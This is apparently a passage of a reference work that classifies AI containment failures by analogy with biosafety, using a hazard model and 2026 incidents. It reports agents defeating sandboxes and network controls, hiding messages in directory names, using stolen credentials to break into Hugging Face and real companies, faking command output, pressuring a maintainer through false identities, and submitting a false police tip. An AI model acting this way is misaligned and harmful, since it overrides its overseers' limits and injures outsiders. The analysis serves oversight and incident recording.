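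"Effect" needs a broad reading. An agent that only reads a stranger's private files may leave them unchanged, but this should still count as an effect because information has left the owner's control. Ying and colleagues include access to resources beyond the task's authority among their types of lost control, which supports this reading. One episode can also contain both a blocked attempt and an effect. Bouke describes a run at OpenAI in May 2026 in which an agent couldn't reach the material it needed and tried a way round. The attempt failed on the channel the agent intended, but an unintended write went through where nothing blocked it. The record should list both the blocked attempt and the containment failure.

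### Separating the agent's part from the barrier's

A count of failures can't show whether an agent pushed constantly against a good barrier or strayed once where there was no barrier. Bouke offers a way to separate these two situations with a method from survival statistics, designed for cases where a patient may die of any one of several causes.

In Bouke's model, a run consists of attempts at the task, up to a fixed budget. An attempt can end the run in three ways: the agent completes the task within its scope, stops safely by declaring the task impossible or handing it to a person, or produces an effect outside the sanctioned set. Bouke calls the third a scope escape. It corresponds to a containment failure caused by an agent, whether or not the agent leaves a sandbox. Otherwise the run continues, sometimes after a barrier has blocked an out-of-scope action. A run can also end when a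 monitor shuts it down. If the budget runs out first, the analysis treats the run as incomplete rather than as a success or a failure.

Each ending has a hazard, which is the probability that it happens at a given attempt if the run has lasted that long. The hazards compete because a run that has stopped safely can't escape afterwards. Bouke then splits the escape hazard, e, into two factors:

e = a × b

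Here a is the chance that the agent attempts something out of scope, and b is the chance that the environment lets such an attempt take effect. Two invented cases show why separating the two is useful.

| | Persistent agent, strong barrier | Restrained agent, no working barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an out-of-scope attempt (a) | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Chance that it takes effect (b) | 0.05 | 1 |
| Escape hazard (e) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
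| Chance of an escape within 50 attempts | 39.5% | 39.5% |
| Average number of blocked attempts per escape | 19 | 0 |

If nothing else ends the run, each attempt has a 99 per cent chance of passing without an escape. The chance that all 50 do is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5 per cent, which leaves a 39.5 per cent chance of at least one escape.

To tell the two cases apart, an investigator needs the logs of blocked attempts as well as the record of escapes. In the first case, the agent oversteps one time in five and the barrier stops nearly all of it, so the developer should look at the agent's training and instructions. In the second, the operator of the test environment should build a barrier. A barrier as good as the one in the first case would lower b to 0.05 and the chance of an escape over 50 attempts to about 2.5 per cent.

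A way for the agent to give up also helps, even if a and b stay the same. With constant hazards, the chance of an escape within K attempts is

(e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ]

where h is the sum of all the hazards that can end the run. Suppose that the task is impossible and that the agent stops safely with probability 0.04 at each attempt. Then h is 0.05, and the chance of an escape over 50 attempts falls from 39.5 to about 18.5 per cent. It can never exceed 20 per cent, however long the run. Without the option to stop, an operator who wanted to keep the risk at or below 5 per cent could allow only five attempts.

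Running several agents quickly uses up that margin. With ten independent agents making five attempts each, the chance that at least one escapes is back to 39.5 per cent. Real agents may not be independent. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents left each other messages through the cache of a shared package service. A trick that one agent found could therefore change the others' chances of escaping.

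Bouke cautions that the split does not identify the agent and the environment as separate causes of a and b, because an agent's attempts depend on what the environment offers and has already blocked, and the chance of success depends on which attempt the agent picks. The example also simplifies by holding the hazards constant. In one study that Bouke re-analyses, agents using one model attempted prohibited actions in 82 per cent of runs and carried them out in 41 per cent, so about half of the runs with an attempt ended in an effect. In another, 23 of 25 runs contained an attempt and only three an effect. These rates are per run, so they can't be used directly in a formula that works per attempt.

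The experiment by Ying and colleagues is easier to interpret. The forbidden tool always worked when it was available, so b was 1, and the fall from 62 per cent to zero came entirely from a change in what the agents attempted. Published incident reports rarely contain enough information to show this. A developer usually writes one because an attempt succeeded, and Bouke's audit of 22 incidents found no report with the counts of blocked and successful attempts needed to estimate b.

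### What crossed, and whether the effect lasts

Once an event has had an effect, which of the four kinds of failure it is depends on what crossed the containment boundary. If copied parameters crossed, it is weight exfiltration. If unauthorised copies that can multiply crossed, it is self-propagation. If actions or credentials crossed, it may be sandbox circumvention, outside resource use or both.

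Credentials cause the most confusion here, because an agent may come across one while doing permitted work. Logging in with a stranger's password counts as outside resource use, but reading a page that contains the password does not if the agent had permission to read the page. Raftari writes of Gemini that the availability of a credential did not confer the authority to use it.

Persistence needs a separate answer because a run's effects can continue after it ends. During a simulated attack exercise, one of Anthropic's models published a malicious package on the Python Package Index, a public library of software. The package was then available to automated scanners and anyone who chose to install it, whatever the agent did next. A copied password also works until someone revokes it. Ying and colleagues have a category for agents that report a task as complete while activity they failed to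 contain continues, so an agent's closing message is poor evidence that an event is over. "Not currently known" should be an available answer, as it is for infections on Form 3.

### One label or several

Giving each event a single label keeps the statistics simple, because the category counts add up to the number of events. But when an event involves several failures, someone has to decide which one determines the label. If the first failure does, a serious intrusion may appear only as sandbox circumvention. Choosing the worst failure instead requires a judgement of severity, which two people may make differently.

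The intrusion into Hugging Face involved two kinds of containment failure. In Raftari's account, OpenAI's agents took control of the machine hosting a test sandbox on 9 July and bypassed the controls on outbound traffic. They then used exposed Hugging Face credentials and flaws in the company's systems to run code on 41 of its production machines. This was sandbox circumvention followed by outside resource use. The agents also downloaded four private code repositories, but this was not weight exfiltration because the repositories did not contain the parameters of the model the agents ran on. Recording only one of the two labels would leave out either the failure of OpenAI's own barrier or the use of Hugging Face's machines.

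On Form 3, the Federal Select Agent Program reaches a workable compromise by asking for one type of incident at the top, covering the rest in separate questions, and having the laboratory attach a timeline. For AI events, the record should list every kind of failure the event involved, in the order they occurred, and mark the first. Annual statistics can then count each event once and report the kinds of failure separately, with a note that the counts by kind add up to more than the number of events.

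Bouke's model can't represent such a chain without an extension, because the first escape ends the run, but Bouke's proposed record can include what followed, such as detection, recovery or a late stop. The more laborious record is worth the effort for serious events. A single label will usually be complete for a minor event, such as an agent fetching a web page outside its scope and doing nothing else.

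### Where published schemes cut differently

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, June 2026) defines a sandbox more broadly, as any controlled and instrumented environment for testing an AI system at bounded risk. This includes robot simulators and supervised field trials as well as isolated computers. Its framework describes a threat by the actor, the path taken, the boundary that fails, the part of the test set-up targeted, the consequence, and the control that should have prevented it.

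The ten threat classes in the framework by Singh and colleagues depend mainly on the actor and the path, so they don't match the four kinds of failure used here. The framework puts an outsider who steals a model's weights under attackers on the infrastructure, and a model that copies out its own weights under misaligned or malicious systems under test. This taxonomy classes both as weight exfiltration. The framework also has no separate class for self-propagation. It is probably more useful for an engineer choosing defences, because the defence depends on the attacker. For comparing events across companies, it is more reliable to classify them by what crossed the boundary, since investigators may know that weights have left a server long before they know who took them.

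Singh and colleagues also distinguish a containment breach, which lets harm out of the test environment, from evidentiary corruption, which damages the test or its records so that people believe a system is safer than it is. The four kinds lack this distinction. The two problems can occur separately. An agent that falsifies a log it has permission to write may not have crossed any boundary, so the five questions would miss it, even though every answer to them relies on logs. A record should therefore include a separate entry on whether the agent could have altered the evidence, and anyone rating the event should treat a "no effect" finding from a compromised log as unknown.

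Ezell and colleagues sort incidents by cause. Their categories are system factors, which include training data and the software around the model; contextual factors, which include the task and the available tools; and cognitive errors, which are failures in how the agent understands a situation, decides or acts. They accept that one factor may fit two categories, and advise analysts to choose whichever helps to find a remedy. That works for an investigation, but it would make yearly counts unreliable, because two analysts could correctly file the same badly designed reward under different categories. The record can list the cause in addition to the kind of failure.

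### How the four kinds map onto biosafety

The following mapping is this reference's own proposal. No biosafety regulator recognises it, and neither Bouke nor Singh and colleagues use it.

| Biosafety event | Kind of AI failure | What the two share | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of the primary barrier | Sandbox circumvention | The closest barrier has failed, whether or not anyone suffers harm | The pathogen itself gets out, whereas an agent's commands can cross while the model stays on its server |
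| Exposure of outsiders | Outside resource use | Contact is enough, and nobody has to prove damage | An exposure affects a body, and outside resource use affects someone's systems or accounts |
| Theft or loss | Weight exfiltration | The holder no longer controls who has the material | A copied file leaves the original in place |
| Infection with onward transmission | Self-propagation | Each new case can produce more | Copies of a model need suitable computers, and someone can switch those off |

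The Federal Select Agent Program uses one word, "release", for the first two rows. AI events need two categories because an agent can reach a stranger's account without passing a barrier, as in the UK AI Security Institute's case. The word "outsiders" is also an adaptation. Occupational exposure concerns laboratory workers, whose closest counterpart would be the developer's other systems. Those systems still count as outside resources if they are beyond the sanctioned scope.

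The third row is the weakest match. A laboratory can discover a theft or loss by counting its vials, but an inventory would not reveal that someone had copied a developer's weights, because the developer would still have every file. The developer has to look for evidence of the copying itself, for instance in records of outgoing traffic.

### Testing the analogy

Agents search for gaps, which pathogens don't do, and this habit comes partly from training. *Benchmark Contamination* notes, from OpenAI's own account, that training had rewarded agents for searching their environment for hidden files and evaluation code. A safety engineer testing a biosafety cabinet's filter can expect the next particle to behave much like the last. But an agent may learn from each blocked attempt and choose a better one, so a barrier that stopped 19 of the last 20 attempts may not stop 19 of the next 20. In Bouke's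 terms, b can change during a run, and a value measured with one model may be too low for a more capable successor.

A stolen culture can die or mutate, but an exact copy of a weights file works as well as the original on suitable hardware. Two of Form 3's questions are therefore much less useful. The quantity taken hardly matters when one copy is enough to make a thousand, and recovering a stolen copy doesn't show that it was the only one. But the software around a model can vary, so investigators looking for further copies of an agent should not rely on finding identical files. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), an agent sometimes changed its own code after failing to break into a machine or to replicate.

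Unlike a virus, an agent can also decide to stop. Google said that Gemini stopped in all three of its intrusions, and an Anthropic research model ended an attack after recognising that its target had nothing to do with the exercise. Both stopped after they had gained access, so these are still containment failures, though shorter than they might have been. Bouke recounts from Anthropic's report that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task with a command that failed because of a misconfiguration, then tried to give up seven more times. A log that recorded only the outcome would make it look as if that model had never tried to stop. The record should therefore state whether and when the agent tried to stop, and whether the system allowed it to.

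The distinction between accident and intent, which separates biosafety from biosecurity, does not transfer well to AI agents. An agent's intrusion has features of both, because nobody at the company wanted it, but the agent acted against a particular target without authorisation. For that reason, none of the five questions is about intent.

The distinction between exposure and infection also applies to AI agents, but people easily lose it when they talk about AI in biological terms. *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* (Rasmussen, 2026), a virologist's satire, retells the year's incidents as laboratory leaks in which viruses "infected" a competitor and the government of Australia. The satire makes a fair point about oversight, but an intrusion corresponds to an exposure in the mapping. It would be an infection with onward transmission only if the agent had set up copies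 of itself that could spread further. The distinction between passing a barrier and reaching someone beyond it also applies to software, as does the distinction between material that a thief has taken and material that multiplies without one.

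## Classifying sandbox circumvention

An event counts as sandbox circumvention if the operator intended a technical barrier to contain an agent and the agent had an effect beyond it. Both conditions need evidence. The UK AI Security Institute's case does not meet the first condition because its testers left internet access open on purpose, so it counts as outside resource use.

Events that pass this test can still need very different repairs. A software maker can fix a flaw that an agent exploited, but not a setting that a customer got wrong. The taxonomy therefore divides sandbox circumvention into three subtypes, building on Raftari's distinction between exploits and misconfigurations.

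### Three ways past a barrier

A *defeated barrier* worked as configured until the agent overcame it, usually by exploiting a flaw in the software. An *open gap* is an unintended way out that exists because someone misconfigured the barrier or never put it in place. A *misused service* is one that the agent used within its existing permissions, but for a purpose the operator never intended.

| Sub-kind | Typical evidence | Who has to fix it |
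|---|---|---|
| Defeated barrier | A refused request followed by success through another route, or a flaw that correct settings would not have closed | The software's maker, who has to repair the flaw, and the operator, who needs a second barrier without the same weakness |
| Open gap | An ordinary connection that works at the first attempt, and settings that differ from the agreed design | Whoever configured the environment, and whoever accepted it without testing it |
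| Misused service | A log of permitted operations with an unintended result | The operator, who has to narrow the permissions or remove the service, since there is no flaw to repair |

Circumvention is hardest to classify when the agent uses a permitted service that has a flaw. An investigator can ask whether the agent's action would have worked if the service had behaved as its maker intended. If so, the agent misused the service. If the action depended on the flaw, the agent defeated a barrier. If correct settings on the same software would have stopped the agent, the failure was an open gap rather than a defeated barrier.

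### The precursors at OpenAI

The intrusion into Hugging Face had a long history and involved both defeated barriers and a misused service. The service was JFrog's Artifactory, which OpenAI used as its internal package service.

The known sequence began in training on 8 May 2026, with the run described earlier in which an agent failed to get online but left a file in the package service. OpenAI had unintentionally given the agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online files it couldn't reach. On 12 May another agent, which was missing a protein database file, left a note in the service asking whether any other agent had it. Agents in other runs found such notes the next day and added their own. OpenAI explains that they used the shared credential it had given them and exploited no vulnerability.

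By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw in the service that let them reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity around the same time. On 26 May, other agents went online through OpenAI's web cache, found six Hugging Face access tokens that their owners had exposed, and used them to set up a relay on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this relay played a part in the July intrusion.

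The next stage took place during ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden string called a flag. On 26 June, agents in this test gained administrator rights over the package service. They kept control of it until 4 July, when their heavy use crashed it. On-call staff had investigated an alert on 27 June but advised that the test could continue.

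OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July. It revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the vulnerable routes, stopped giving new runs the shared credential and reported the flaw to JFrog. It then switched to a freshly built copy of the service, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

These were sensible repairs for a defeated barrier, but they didn't deal with the misused service. Agents could still create directories in the rebuilt service with only the minimal permissions for installing packages, and on 8 July they began to write messages in the directory names. OpenAI had also trained the research model behind most of these agents while the earlier message board was in use, so deleting the old messages didn't remove whatever the model had learned from them. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't yet understood why the messages mattered.

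### The intrusion of July 2026

On 8 July agents reached the public internet again, through a different, previously unknown flaw in the package service. On 9 July two agents separately took control of the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox. One of them then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt. The agent then got around those controls through the package service. In the biosafety pairing used here, that agent passed the primary barrier, then passed the secondary barrier after one failed attempt.

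Agents also broke into a test application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, and used it as a base for further work. Modal's own platform remained secure. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board.

The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents first extracted confidential data from one of Hugging Face's servers, and later that day ran their own commands on it. In under 13 hours they went from controlling a single program on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. Besides access to the 41 production machines and four private code repositories, they obtained credentials for Hugging Face's private network and its internal messaging system. They also altered a private code repository, but the change never reached production.

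METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Two staff members from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, worked on the investigation at OpenAI's offices with a scientist from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

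Most of the agents on the board had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Within hours they worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

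Many agents stopped running at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. On 19 July, agents gained control of an OpenAI machine that hosted the package service, and then of the group of servers around it. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring. The next day, OpenAI linked the Hugging Face intrusion to its agents and cut its research sandboxes off from the package service.

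The stages classify as follows.

| Date in 2026 | What happened at the barrier | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | The attempt to reach the internet failed, but the service accepted an unintended file | Blocked attempt and misused service |
| 12–13 May | Agents in separate runs exchanged notes using existing permissions | Misused service |
| 13 and 26 May | Agents went online through the web cache and used strangers' Hugging Face tokens | Outside resource use |
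| 26 May | A flaw in the package service gave agents internet access | Defeated barrier |
| 26 June–4 July | Agents took administrator control of the package service | Defeated barrier |
| 8 July | A new flaw gave internet access, and directory names carried messages | Defeated barrier and misused service |
| 9 July | Agents took over the machine beneath the sandbox, and one got round the network controls after a refusal | Two defeated barriers, with a blocked attempt between them |
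| 9–13 July | Agents broke into the Modal customer's application and Hugging Face's systems | Outside resource use |
| 19 July | Agents took over the machine hosting the package service and the servers around it | Defeated barrier |

Most of the evidence for these labels comes from OpenAI. METR's agreement with the company covered the agents' behaviour and reasoning but excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. METR also didn't check OpenAI's technical report. It had to rely heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and warns that these agents made errors.

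The transcripts are imperfect evidence. METR found at least 96 in which an agent had faked the output of a command, always in what looked like a small test. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may concern different runs or different logs, but they're hard to reconcile as they stand. Network records kept outside the agents' reach would be better evidence of which barrier failed.

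### Environments that were open by mistake

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own tests for similar events. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. Anthropic found three incidents across six runs, all in environments built by the testing company Irregular, where the model had internet access despite being told in the prompt that it did not.

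In the most serious incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published the malicious software package described earlier. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company whose credentials the model then used. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

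All three are open gaps, followed by outside resource use. Claude exploited weaknesses in the victims' systems, but it didn't need to exploit anything to get online. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs during them could have revealed the problem sooner. The 2014 anthrax event at CDC is a close laboratory parallel, because both organizations relaxed their safeguards based on a mistaken belief. Anthropic believed that the environment was closed.

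The six runs don't give a failure rate of six in 141,006, because the total includes runs that may never have had an open connection and the search missed some that did. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, examined the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

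Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Irregular as calling Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Meta's model exploited a vulnerability in the third party's service rather than in the sandbox, so this case is also an open gap followed by outside resource use.

The Gemini case also fits this pattern. In May 2026, during tests by Irregular, the model guessed a password at one company and used exposed credentials at two others. This classification is less certain than that of the Anthropic case, because Raftari found no technical report from Google and relied on statements to journalists.

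Anthropic and the testing company, Irregular, describe the Anthropic cases differently, and the difference could change the label. *AI Security Test Targeted Real Companies After a Naming Error* (Freestone, 2026) reports Irregular's account, in which the models had "permitted internet access" and exceeded the intended scope of the test. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. If both companies had meant the internet to be available, there would have been no barrier, and the events would count only as outside resource use. If the developer had approved only a closed environment, a reasonable rule is to label the case an open gap and record the testing company's different understanding beside the label. Otherwise a contractor's mistake could widen the sanctioned scope after the fact.

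### The dispute over "escape"

News coverage often described all of this as "escape". CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* reported that Anthropic's models "managed to escape", although Anthropic had written that Claude never deliberately tried to leave its test environment. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, responded to Anthropic's disclosure with "It happened again!" and saw a pattern forming. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, argues that the OpenAI and Anthropic records are "not interchangeable" because the environments, technical paths and reported consequences all differed. Raftari objects that even for OpenAI alone, "escaped virtual containment" treats several separate failures as one.

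The wording reflects a disagreement about causes. One view, which Anthropic took in July, is that these were mainly configuration failures. It described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a fault in the model's own goals or conduct. It still believes that none of them would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Bouke found that the environment had allowed an out-of-scope effect in 20 of 22 published incidents, though that figure partly reflects which incidents companies choose to publish.

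The opposing view puts more weight on models that keep going when they should stop. Bouke's audit supports this too, since agents continued rather than stopped in 13 of the 22 incidents. OpenAI's figures are more specific. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The other 700 tasks accounted for only 7 per cent. Bouke calculates from this that a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to come up:

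(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them reason. Training had encouraged some of this behaviour. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent gave itself administrator rights and changed the time, and the training process rewarded it. Attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

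By September Anthropic had also moved towards this view. It re-ran its models from points within the incident transcripts, after changing the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 barely changed its actions when it was made clearer that it was not in a simulation, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, however, attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model that had stopped on its own may have done so by chance, because it carried on in most of the re-runs. Anthropic now describes the problem as biased reasoning combined with recklessness.

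Newer models do better, but the barrier still matters. In Anthropic's simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI found in early experiments that the instructions and software around its released products could make attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym over a hundred times less likely. If that reduction had applied evenly to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would still have attacked, and one agent's discovery had been enough to start hundreds of others working.

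Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think stronger security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI's case supports this view, because its agents found a new way out within days of the repairs. In Anthropic's cases, the harm could not have happened without the open connection, but the models' conduct determined the extent of the harm.

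"Escape" is a fair description of what OpenAI's agents did on 9 July, but it is misleading for the Anthropic, Meta and Gemini cases. An incident record can avoid the word by naming the barrier that failed and describing the model's conduct in a separate entry, so that one can be revised without the other. Between July and September, for example, Anthropic changed its explanation of why its models had behaved as they did, but not its finding that they had gone through an open connection.

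### Common misclassifications

The easiest mistake is to treat an instruction as a barrier. The statement "You have no internet access" neither blocks access nor forbids it. In Anthropic's tests the statement was false, and none of the prompts specified which systems were off limits. The incidents in those tests count as sandbox circumvention because the isolation Anthropic intended was missing, regardless of the prompt's wording. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have prevented them, so such instructions are worth giving, but they belong in a different part of the record from barriers.

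Another mistake is to count the victim's defences as part of the sandbox. Hugging Face's access controls existed to keep intruders out, and OpenAI's agents had already escaped their own sandbox when they reached those controls. Counting the controls as part of the sandbox would overstate the number of sandbox failures and suggest that the victim had been responsible for containing someone else's agent.

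Technical difficulty is also a poor guide to classification. Whether an agent escaped its sandbox is separate from how sophisticated its actions were, though Irregular mentioned both together when it said that the Meta case involved no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". An agent can pass through an open gap with an ordinary web request, or carry out a sophisticated attack over a connection its operator deliberately provided.

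Finally, an event can be sandbox circumvention even if nothing leaves the company. In May, agents exchanged notes between separate runs that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. The notes stayed on OpenAI's own network, but by July the agents were using the same method to share stolen credentials.

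## Classifying the use of outside systems and resources

An event counts as outside resource use if the agent used a system or resource without the operator's permission, however it gained access. When the operator's instructions don't mention a system, the classification depends on whether the system's owner consented, under the default proposed earlier. If an operator knowingly sends an agent to attack a company, the operator has used the agent to commit a crime, but containment has not failed because the agent stayed within its scope.

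The four subtypes below are a proposal. They separate events that need different work afterwards, and one event can belong to several.

| Subtype | What the agent used | What has to happen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed or stolen credentials | Someone else's password, key or token | The owner revokes it and checks every system it opens |
| Third-party systems acted upon | Someone's website, server, records or project | The owner finds out what the agent read or changed, and reverses it |
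| Computing power or money taken | Processors, paid services or funds | Someone stops the use and settles the cost |
| Public services used for storage or messages | A file host, wiki, code platform or package library that anyone may use | The service removes what the agent left, and the operator checks who else found it |

### An incident without an escape

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It ran one challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI found that in 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July.

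According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3 per cent). The 44 runs with other models produced no such actions. These rates are a poor guide to other tasks, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

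That agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* names the project as myNetwork. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the change would install malware. The agent used a separate false account to discredit him and edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but the maintainer refused the code.

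The agent also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One member of the public opened the code, but inside an isolated environment built for suspicious software. Another agent left public messages on GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts.

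AISI had deliberately given agents internet access so they could download tools. Its security team noticed the activity only because the agent used Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. AISI states that no agent escaped the sandbox or tried to, and that none attacked AISI's own systems.

A register that recorded only escapes would therefore list 122 runs and no incidents. Its readers could conclude that nothing needed repair, or that a stronger virtual machine would help, although the virtual machines had held. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and instead tightened internet access, began monitoring runs in progress and reassessed how it designs its tests. It resumed most evaluations around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

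Even a scheme that includes the event can misdescribe it as an escape. Bouke counts the AISI case among the 19 of 22 incidents with open outbound access "from an environment meant to be isolated", but AISI had not meant to isolate its environment from the internet.

In this taxonomy, the event is a containment failure because the accounts, messages and proposed code all reached people outside the test. Its subtypes are acting on third-party systems and using public services for messages. The attempt to have the code accepted is also a near miss, since a person stopped it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

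Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, disputes that the models broke any rules. He concludes from the exact prompt, which AISI published, that the models found loopholes by taking their instructions too literally. The law firm Pinsent Masons makes a similar point, quoting AISI's technical report that nobody had "explicitly told" the agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet. This is a fair criticism of the prompt, but the maintainers hadn't agreed to be part of a test, and the default rule put their project out of scope even without a written ban.

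The missing ban is probably not the whole explanation either. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though to a lesser extent. A model's stated belief that a target is simulated is therefore weak evidence of why it attacked.

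### Credentials, computing power and public services

Stolen credentials can keep an incident open after the rest of it has ended. In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the Python Package Index, which automatically removed it (Virtualization Review, 2026). The code had already sent a security company's credentials to a collection point that the model had set up, and removing the package did not cancel them. According to a comparison of the summer's disclosures by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, none of the organisations in Anthropic's July cases had noticed the activity, so the company had no reason to cancel the credentials itself. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July.

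The Australian case involves both a credential and a third party's system. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent under evaluation reached an Australian government statistics portal. OpenAI detected this 54 days later, on 11 August, and the case became public on 24 September. Bouke attributes the effect to open internet access, an exposed or shared credential, and permissions on a live system. Bouke also says it is unknown whether the agent could have finished its task legitimately and whether it stopped on its own. The persistence entry should therefore be "not currently known".

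ROME, an agent built by researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, took computing power during training by diverting processors to mine cryptocurrency, according to *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced it. The agent also opened a reverse tunnel, a connection started from inside a network that lets an outside computer in. Its tasks required neither action. The team started investigating after a cloud firewall reported security violations coming from the training servers. They first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder, then matched the times of the alerts to the agent's actions.

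Those processors belonged to the developer, but they count as outside resources because the operator had approved them only for training. If the team intended its network controls to prevent such tunnels, the event was also sandbox circumvention.

Use of public services is the hardest subtype to notice, because each action may be one that any member of the public can take. Five of the 22 incidents in Bouke's audit involve a public host, registry or wiki that agents used as a channel. In one, agents in training turned a dormant wiki into a message board. In others, agents posted users' images to hosting sites or uploaded files so that they could cite them. A record needs to list everyone affected, since posting the images took up a little of the host's storage but also cost users control of their pictures.

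Another of the five dates from May 2026, when agents in training used a public package registry as a way out of their environment. This is probably the flood of packages on RubyGems, the public registry for Ruby packages, although Bouke does not name the registry and grades the evidence as medium. A package registry has to accept uploads from strangers to be useful. A flood of unwanted packages can take up the time of the people who run the registry, where a single one would only be a nuisance, so the record should give the number of uploads as well as the service's name.

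### Anthropic's October report and the police tip

Most of these cases came from hacking tests or from training. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder behaviour, some of it on websites run by US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic sorts the cases into four groups by what Claude did, and these correspond only loosely to the subtypes here.

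| Anthropic's group | Classification here |
|---|---|
| Exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | Third-party system acted upon |
| Submitting a sensitive form on a real website | Third-party system acted upon |
| Working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee | Credentials if Claude used someone else's token, and money taken if it avoided a fee |
| Using link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web tool | Public service used, and also sandbox circumvention if the limits were meant as a barrier |

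The second group includes the false tip to the police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the site had no description of the perpetrator. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

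The form isn't in scope just because that list omits it. Anthropic describes the group as forms that Claude submitted "when it should not have", and an operator who approves practice tasks on webpages has not approved false witness statements. A complete list of banned actions is probably impossible to write, so an investigator has to judge what the operator would have approved and note in the record that this judgment is partly an inference.

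The Philadelphia police learned of the tip on 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent it. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). This is better classified as a containment failure with a small effect than as a blocked attempt, because the form accepted and stored the tip, even though the spam filter kept it from reaching an investigator.

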